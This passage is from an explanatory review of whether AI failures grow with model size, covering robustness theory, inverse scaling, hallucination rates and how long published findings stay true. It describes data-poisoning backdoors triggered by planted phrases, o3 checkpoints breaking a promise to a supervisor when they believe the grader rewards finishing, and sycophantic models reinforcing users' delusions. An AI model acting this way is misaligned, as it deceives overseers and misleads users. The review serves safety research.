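A different proof suggests that some networks are vulnerable because they are too small. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) study how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. Suppose a network outputs +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and its answer switches at zero. If L is 2, the input must change by at least 0.5 to switch the answer, but if L is 100, a change of 0.01 might be enough.

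As a rule of thumb, a network needs about n parameters to fit n training examples, just as n equations usually need n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting the examples smoothly takes about n·d parameters, where d is again the dimension of the input. Their law of robustness, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

L ≥ √(nd/p),

where p is the number of parameters. For example, a standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A network with 60,000 parameters might fit them, but the law would put its Lipschitz constant at 28 or more. To bring that limit down to 1, it would need about 47 million parameters.

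The proof uses the same geometry as the cap argument. When data are spread out in many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every point, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The probability that one particular function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

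The law applies only when the labels contain some noise and the network fits the training data so closely that it also fits part of that noise. Stopping training early enough can prevent this. The data must also be spread out, though they may form several clusters. For data on some curved surfaces, Bubeck and Sellke proved that d can be the dimension of the surface instead of the number of pixels. The objection that natural images fill little of the cube therefore applies less to the law than to Shafahi and colleagues' theorem.

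No training method can make a network with too few parameters both fit noisy data closely and change its output smoothly everywhere, so robustness requires a large enough network. This counts against the growth claim because a larger network can be less fragile, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which larger networks were more robust. They estimate that robustly recognizing the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that researchers had trained for this purpose had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this comparison highly speculative, mainly because nobody knows the right value of d for photographs.

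Later work has extended the law to more networks and kinds of data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement of about n·d parameters for classifiers, which output a category instead of a number. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers data with more extreme values than the original proof allowed, under an additional condition on the network's capacity. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weight size for a common type of two-layer network, which needs roughly one unit per training example to fit the data smoothly. The law still requires the limit for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate it.

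How strong a bound can be proved depends heavily on whether the data is assumed to be spread out. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption, but its bound for arbitrary data is only about n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. For a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, that is about 1.01, compared with 1 for a single example.

### Whether training finds a smooth solution

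The law of robustness sets a minimum size but does not show that a network above the minimum will be robust. Bubeck and Sellke prove that about n·d parameters are enough by constructing a function with a small bump around each training example. The function stores every example's label and changes smoothly between examples. But it outputs zero for any new image far from all the stored ones, so it can be smooth without having learned to recognise anything.

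*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies how smoothness on the training data relates to robustness on new data, a problem Bubeck and Sellke left open. The paper proves that even a smooth network, if it fits noise in its training labels, can have a larger error under attack on new inputs than on its training inputs. It does not show that ordinary training will find a smooth network.

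Training can make a network vulnerable even when it is large enough to be perfectly robust. In experiments on spheres, Gilmer and colleagues started one such network at a solution with no errors and continued to train it in the usual way. Its average performance on test points, as measured by the training objective, kept improving, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Greater confidence on typical points improved the objective, and rare errors elsewhere had almost no effect on the average.

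## Experiments that vary the size and training of artificial networks

Proofs can show that a certain kind of network must fail somewhere, but finding out whether larger networks fail more often requires experiments. The cleanest design is to train several networks that differ only in size and give them all the same test. Commercial products rarely allow this kind of comparison, but in 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a collection of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. If the large Pythia models consistently show a fault that the small ones lack, size is the likely cause.

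Comparing models from the same family does not always isolate the effect of size either, because developers usually train larger models on more text. Post-training can also differ between sizes. The Chinese company Alibaba trained the smaller models in its Qwen3 family partly to imitate the outputs of larger ones, so if a fault appears at every size, the small models may have copied it.

Researchers can study training separately from size by saving copies of one network at several points during training. These copies, called checkpoints, have the same number of parameters, so any difference between them must come from the training in between.

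### Forgetting old tasks

Training a network on a new task changes weights that it needs for old tasks, and its performance on those tasks can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 2022 Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer trained image-recognition networks of different sizes on one set of categories and then on another, and retested them on the first. Networks that had already been trained on a large, general collection of images forgot much less than networks that started from random weights. Among these pretrained networks, the larger ones forgot less, and so did those pretrained on more images.

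The larger networks also represented different categories more independently, so a change to one category was less likely to disturb another. This may be partly because two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

Early results for language models were less encouraging. In 2023 Yun Luo and colleagues trained models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters on a series of new tasks and found that the larger ones forgot more. They suggested that this was because the larger models started with higher scores. A model that falls from 80% to 60% on a test has forgotten more than one that falls from 50% to 40%, but it still scores higher.

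Preventing most forgetting also takes only a little extra training, as long as some of the old data is kept. In 2022 Thomas Scialom and colleagues taught language models a series of new tasks and mixed in about 1% of the old training data. The models learned the new tasks and kept most of their old abilities.

### Inverse scaling

Performance that gets worse as a model grows is called inverse scaling. In 2022 a group of AI safety researchers ran a contest to find tasks that show it, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which found 11. One task asked models to end a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to continue with "fonder" instead, because they had learned the proverb better.

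In another task, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision. In the worked examples they were given, good bets always won and bad bets always lost. The final question described a bad bet that happened to win. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to call it a good decision, apparently because they had picked up the misleading pattern in the examples.

Many of these trends reversed within months. Jason Wei and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on a model with 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size at first but rose again in the largest model. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 answered the questions about bets correctly.

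A likely explanation is that each of these tasks contains an easier task that acts as a distraction. A child who cannot read has no trouble naming the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue, but a child who has just learned to read may say "red". Similarly, a small model may not have learned the proverb, a medium one may have learned it but fail to follow the instruction, and a large one may have learned it and still follow the instruction. Researchers who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that the failure grows with size.

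A model of fixed size can also make more errors when it does more computation before answering. In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues gave language models simple counting questions that contained irrelevant numbers. Anthropic's models of the time became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, because the irrelevant numbers distracted them. OpenAI's models resisted these distractions but had other weaknesses. This failure depends on the length of the reasoning and on how developers trained the model, so it is not a direct effect of having more parameters.

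### Failures that size leaves nearly unchanged

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant documents that teach them a hidden behaviour, which is called data poisoning. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to meaningless text. The attack was unreliable with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared.

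The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data, although many security researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents were a far smaller share of its data, about 0.00016%. The result held when Souly and colleagues trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of text.

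The failure did not grow with model size, but larger training sets may still make it more likely, because they draw on more sources where attackers could plant 250 documents. The experiment tested a fairly harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest. Further training on clean text weakened the effect, so developers can use it to reduce the damage, in addition to filtering the data.

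Model size seems to matter more when harmful data is added later in training. In 2024 Dillon Bowen and colleagues trained existing models with about 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on small datasets that contained some harmful examples. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, although one family of models did not follow the trend. Learning quickly from a few examples is normally an advantage, so the greater risk in larger models is part of a trade-off.

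Models can also make fewer mistakes but still make mistakes of the same kinds. *CritICL* compares wrong answers to mathematics problems within two model families, Qwen and Llama. The 20 most common types of error had similar relative frequencies in Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Another language model labelled the errors, so the categories may be imprecise, but they were accurate enough to be useful. When the prompt included critiques of small models' mistakes instead of five correct solutions, the largest Qwen model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 80.5% to 84.0%.

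Increasing a network's size also does not reliably stop deliberately altered inputs from fooling it. Under the law of robustness, a network must be large to behave smoothly, but a large network may still not be smooth. In 2025 Nikolaus Howe and colleagues tested language models across a roughly thousandfold range of sizes and found that larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Adversarial training helped at every size, and larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from it. Attackers still had the advantage, because when a defender doubled the computation used for this training, they could keep up without doubling theirs. But the defence became more effective as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

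An earlier study of small photographs suggests that some of the remaining errors come from the altered pictures rather than the network. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified about 74% of photographs that had been altered to fool it, a record at the time. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. People also classified about 90% of the altered photographs correctly, because some of the changes had made the pictures look like something else.

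### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An error rate does not show whether a model gives the same wrong answer every time or a different one at each attempt. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is easy to correct, but one that is sometimes two kilograms too high and sometimes two too low is not. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how this difference changes with the size of language models. They started from a standard formula in statistics,

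error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same errors every time and approaches 1 if nearly all of its error comes from inconsistency.

In the coding tasks, for example, each attempt scores 1 if the program passes a check and 0 if it fails. If a share p of the attempts pass, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

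| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A model can therefore perform well and still have high error-incoherence. A model that passes a check 90% of the time has much higher error-incoherence than one that always fails, but it is far more useful.

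To study the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters questions from tests of general knowledge and graduate-level science, and collected at least 30 answers to each question. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about each, since models did worse on questions that took longer.

Larger models made fewer errors overall, and performance improved fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, because variance there fell more slowly than bias. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar result on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. The smaller Qwen3 models had partly learned from larger ones, so the comparison does not isolate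 the effect of size.

Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from an artificial task. They wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl in small steps, and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate it. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but they apparently learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. As size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so inconsistency made up more of the remaining error.

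#### Longer reasoning

Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Across the tasks, errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were similarly accurate.

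*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that perhaps a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers to a question, while a longer one can support almost any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers, whoever made them. Hägele and colleagues' own results also suggest that reasoning for longer is not harmful in itself. When they allowed models more reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model but one.

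Averaging several attempts is a more dependable remedy. If a model answers a question E times independently, averaging the answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. With a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern for averages of up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. The method requires more computation, and it works poorly for actions in the world, because an action such as sending an email cannot be repeated and averaged.

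#### The survey and the critics

The idea behind the study came from a survey that one of its researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023. Four people listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, institutions and AI models. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by how well a single consistent goal could explain their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence generally ranked lower for consistency. None of the participants knew the hypothesis, but there were few of them, and the survey measured their impressions rather than the entities' actual behaviour. A large company may seem less consistent than a worm simply because it has more goals.

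RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, objected that the study emphasised a minority of its results on size. In most experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. RobertM also objected to the measure, since a model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never failed.

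In online replies to the criticism, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that their blog post overstated the implications for AI safety, and they revised the post. But they maintained that greater size does not reliably make errors more consistent, and that the link between consistency and task length is very robust. One commenter added that randomness can be a sign of skill, because the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

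The experiments therefore give little support to the growth claim. Total error fell as models grew, and the type of error that remained depended on how hard the task was. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they expect consistent errors to dominate in systems whose training rewards the wrong thing.

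### Longer tasks

Small differences in reliability have large effects on long tasks. The table shows this for a system that makes independent errors and cannot correct them.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate per step tenfold lets a network manage tasks about ten times as long. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is such a cut, but a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

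In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and at every step the model had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on the first step. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

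But the errors were not independent. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes made models more likely to make new ones. The researchers confirmed this by planting errors in the record of earlier steps. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. The simple calculation can therefore overestimate the success of a system whose errors lead to more errors, and underestimate the success of one that corrects them.

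### More training

Extra training can introduce a failure without changing the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores a model's work. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that its developers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but does the task properly because it works out that the grader would probably notice. This model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, but it cannot be reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader.

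Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts to please the grader behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to change the copies' beliefs about the grader. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

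The researchers applied this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on trivial style choices, such as the type of quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, how much the models favored one over the other changed little during training. The models had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to anything they had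 read.

These numbers do not describe the released version of o3. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test. The invented documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the earlier checkpoint broke the promise less often than the original model. Comparing the two copies reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The effect also does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase. The two models differ in both data and training methods, so the result does not show which difference matters, but it counts against the claim that reinforcement learning always produces more reward-seeking.

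What the training rewards seems to matter. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the same number of parameters. The version trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

#### Why reward-seeking might spread

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when longer or more varied training should favour reward-seeking. In the model, an AI can approach each task either by reasoning about the grader or by using a skill specific to that task. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and practice improves it.

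On a single task, reward-seeking becomes dominant only if it starts with an advantage or improves faster than the task-specific skill. When there are many different tasks, reward-seeking also benefits from being useful in all of them, while a skill specific to one task helps little with the others. Similarly, a student who learns to guess what examiners want can use that ability in every exam. In the simulations, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very rare at first, if the training was varied enough.

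This conclusion holds only if reward-seeking helps on average and carries over from task to task at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that practice in one approach does not improve the other. And variety favours any ability that is useful in many tasks, including harmless abilities such as arithmetic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general theory of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The theory divides the change in a trait's frequency into separate, measurable training pressures, and the researchers tested it on several language models. Most arguments about how traits spread are still qualitative, and such measurements would let researchers compare and test them. Developers could also use the measurements to change the training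 that causes a bad trait, instead of trying to remove the trait afterwards.

### Is greater reliability too expensive?

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues from scaling laws that failures may shrink with size, but too slowly to matter. If error falls in proportion to 1/N^α, where N is the amount of resources, a tenfold cut in error takes 10^(1/α) times the resources. Many scientific simulations have an α of 0.5, so a tenfold cut takes 100 times the resources. For language models, Coveney and Succi use an α of 0.1, which they consider generous. A tenfold cut then takes ten billion times the resources, and doubling the resources reduces error by only about 7%.

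They also suggest that the exponent is small because networks need nonlinear steps to learn complicated patterns, and these steps can make extreme outputs more common. Extreme errors take far more data to average out. They also point to the many accidental correlations in large datasets. They report no experiment showing that either explanation accounts for the exponents.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to text-prediction error, which is a poor measure of reliability. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that lower prediction error does not always mean better answers. Part of the error comes from unpredictable text, which a model does not need to predict to be reliable.

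Their exponents come from a 2020 study whose formula had no separate term for this unpredictable part. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues included one and estimated exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. With those values, cutting the avoidable error tenfold requires about 900 times as many parameters and 3,700 times as much text. Computation rises roughly with the product of the two, so it would increase about three million times, which is still an extremely large increase but thousands of times smaller than ten billion.

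A scaling law also describes one way of building and training models, and its exponent does not limit the better methods that developers keep finding. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. The two took about the same amount of computation to train, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

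Reliability can also improve without any change in prediction error. Coveney and Succi themselves suggest letting a language model propose ideas while other components evaluate them. If a separate check catches 99% of a model's mistakes and the model can try again, very few mistakes get through. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests.

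## Failure rates in successive released AI models

Released AI models differ in data, training and tools as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size the way comparing the Pythia models can. It can show which failures last as developers build new models. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models by repeating the experiments on 20 newer models. Eight developers released these models, both large and small, between July 2024 and September 2026.

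For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then divided the effect's strength on 30 September 2026 by its strength in the original paper to get the relative effect size, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as it was and 0 if it has disappeared. A finding has "expired" if its relative effect size is a fifth or less.

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. If we measure the effect as the share of invented citations, this finding expires once the trend line falls to 11%, a fifth of the original rate.

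By the end of September 2026, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted, and 3 (6%) had strengthened. These results are evidence against a general claim that failures grow with scale, since most of the failures became rarer or milder as developers released more capable models.

A failure can count as "expired" and still occur. At the cut-off in the citation example, one citation in nine would still be fake, and a trend line can fall below the cut-off while some individual models still fail often. On invented citations, the leading models have done much better than the cut-off requires. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, describes their rate as at or approaching zero.

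The findings that no longer hold lasted about 16 months after publication on average, according to Губайловский's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Models' tendency to reason for too long about simple arithmetic disappeared within six weeks. Their tendency to stereotype Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the comparison appeared online. A new paper about a failure may therefore describe a model that most people no longer use.

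### Why some failures faded and others grew

Most of the findings that no longer hold concern mistakes on tasks with a correct answer, such as counting the letters in a word, doing arithmetic in an unfamiliar number base or finding a fact in the middle of a long document. Developers can check such answers automatically and reward a model for getting them right. Invented citations also belong to this group, because a program can check whether a cited work exists.

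The findings that weakened include the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B often cannot work out that B is A. For example, it may know who a film star's mother is but fail to name the star when asked who her son is. A model learns to predict the text that comes next, so learning a fact in one direction does not automatically help it recall the fact in the other. Hallucinations about niche subjects also became less common but did not disappear. This fits the proofs about facts that appear only once in the training data, since better training cannot supply a fact that the data lacks.

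Social biases weakened as well, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, became less effective. The jailbreak result probably overstates the improvement, because Queen and Zou repeated the original experiments, and a model that resists a well-known attack from 2023 may still be vulnerable to newer attacks.

The three findings that strengthened were

- AI judges' preference for their own answers;
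- praise that follows the user's own preference;
- uneven choices when a model has to produce random numbers.

Developers have no simple standard for how much praise a poem deserves, and users may reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model praised even harmful ideas. Губайловский reports that the company admitted relying too much on users' immediate likes and dislikes in training. Training may also explain why models choose random numbers unevenly. Rewarding a single best answer could teach a model to answer "7" almost every time someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10, a task that a one-line program can do correctly.

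Self-preference may be fair judgement rather than failure. If a model is better at mathematics than its competitors, a fair judge should prefer its answers, even when the judge is the same model. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics and programming questions with checkable answers, and found that stronger models preferred their own answers mainly because those answers were better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may favour its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the question, and might make the same choice if another model had written that answer. The increase that Queen and Zou measured could therefore reflect greater skill, greater bias or both.

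The difference between checkable mistakes and matters of preference does not explain everything. Six of the eleven findings about flattery and deception expired, including the finding that models abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But many models still abandon a correct answer when they read a coherent argument for a wrong one. In *Who Flips?*, seven leading models read such an argument after answering a multiple-choice question correctly. They switched to the wrong option between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, depending on the model. Social pressure and plausible arguments may exploit different weaknesses, so a model could learn to resist one but not the other.

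### Current hallucination rates

A test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, measures how much a model knows separately from how it responds when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without tools such as web search.

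Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate leaves out those correct answers:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 5. Its hallucination rate is 15/20, or 75%, although only 15% of its replies are false. A second model that answers 50 correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 45 has a rate of only 5/50, or 10%. It gives fewer correct answers than the first model but is much more likely to decline when it doesn't have the correct answer.

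A third measure, the Omniscience Index, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest reasoning setting, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, or roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly (its hallucination rate).

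Other models decline to answer far more often. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this Google model has the lowest rate of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. The figure is less certain than one from Artificial Analysis because it comes from a news site, but even a rate three times as high would be far below Fable's. The table compares these two models with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025 that was tested on the original version of the test.

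| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45% or more | 2.3% or less | 53% or less | 4.2% |

The figures of 88% and 4.2% for Google's models are not exactly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and added new ones. These changes could account for part of the fall, but probably not most of it.

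These rates are hard to relate to size because the developers of most leading models do not publish parameter counts. Artificial Analysis plots hallucination rates against total parameters only for models with open weights. One early result suggests that greater size improves accuracy but does not necessarily reduce hallucination rates. When the test first appeared, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, which Artificial Analysis (2025) thought might be due to its reported 3 trillion parameters, but Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates.

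A model's hallucination rate can also change greatly without a change in its size. Kalai and colleagues tried a consistency check in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. Judging by the models' scores, the check lowered the rate from about 97% to 23% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 86% to 24% for GPT-5. Both models also gave fewer correct answers with the check.

Developers now have slightly more reason to accept this trade-off. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and, separately, avoiding hallucination at 5%. A model that declined every question would earn the full 5% for avoiding hallucination but nothing for accuracy.

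New models have lower failure rates, but failures still occur in ordinary use. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 citations invented by AI. Voss cites a public count of US court cases with AI-invented citations, which rose from roughly 200 to 1,598 in the year to June 2026.

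These totals can rise while the failure rate falls. If a new model produces a tenth as many fabricated citations per document but people use it for twenty times as many documents, the total doubles. Some writers also still use older or cheaper models, and others may not check references because the model is usually right.

### Changes from one version to the next

A change in an AI model's behaviour can easily look like a loss of ability. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime, using only prime numbers. VentureBeat reported that the success rate fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The March version tended to call any number prime and the June version tended to call any number composite, so neither had shown much ability to tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the model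 had lost capability, although it now responded differently to certain prompts.

Failures in long conversations are even harder to compare, because they depend on how a person accesses the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used another AI model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two older OpenAI models, ChatGPT-4o and its successor ChatGPT-5. Two research assistants rated how often and how strongly each model flattered the user, reinforced delusions, raised the emotional tone or gave harmful advice.

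In the chat window, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much of this behaviour as ChatGPT-5. But ChatGPT-4o was almost twice as bad when researchers reached it through the developer interface, which most automated tests use. When Kirgis and colleagues retested that interface two months later, the behaviour had completely reversed. A failure rate for a named model may therefore be out of date even before a new model replaces it. ChatGPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user.

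Such changes also occur in models with open weights, where researchers can be sure which version they are testing. *The Moving Target* followed four families of open models through three generations each, using five tests related to trustworthiness. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than chance would explain, so a safety score for one generation is weak evidence about the next. The study measured the size of the changes but not their direction, so it does not show whether the models became more or less trustworthy.

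Some changes between successive models are shifts in taste and not obviously failures. When reviewing scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.6 listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 18% of its reviews, while Claude models from Opus 5 onwards did so in 50% to 67%, according to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026). A researcher studying how AI reviewers treat cautious authors would therefore get a different answer depending on the model generation.

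### Why the decline may be misleading

Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which developers also read. Once people began mocking language models for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", every developer had a reason to fix the problem. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time on "producing models that respond to observed problems". A failure that developers have fixed was avoidable, whatever the size of the model. But obscure failures may disappear more slowly than famous ones, so the share of all failures that have expired could be well below 44%.

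Some of the original effects may also have been exaggerated, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results, and striking results are more likely to be partly due to chance. When researchers repeated studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the effects were about half as large as the originals on average. If findings about language models were similarly inflated, a relative effect size of 0.5 could appear without any change in the models. The trend line helps to distinguish exaggeration from real improvement, because an exaggerated effect would be weak in the older models too, while real improvement should make the effect decline with release date.

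The most direct check would be to repeat each experiment on the original model, but this is often impossible. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major developers. Of these, 34.3% relied on at least one model that had been shut down by June 2026.

A model can also score better on a test without improving at what the test is meant to measure. *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an example from research at Stanford University. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them. A biased model can look fair if it detects the omission and chooses "unknown", and an unbiased model that misses the omission can look prejudiced. Some of the decline in measured bias may therefore come from models getting better at recognising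 when a question lacks the information needed to answer it.

Some newer models may recognise the material in a test. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the titles of 60 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference and recognised 28. It named a first author for 27 of them, correctly each time, and did not claim to recognise any of 20 invented titles. Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised only one paper, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none. A model that has read about an experiment may recognise which behaviour the researchers are looking for, so repeating a famous experiment word for word can underestimate the failure.

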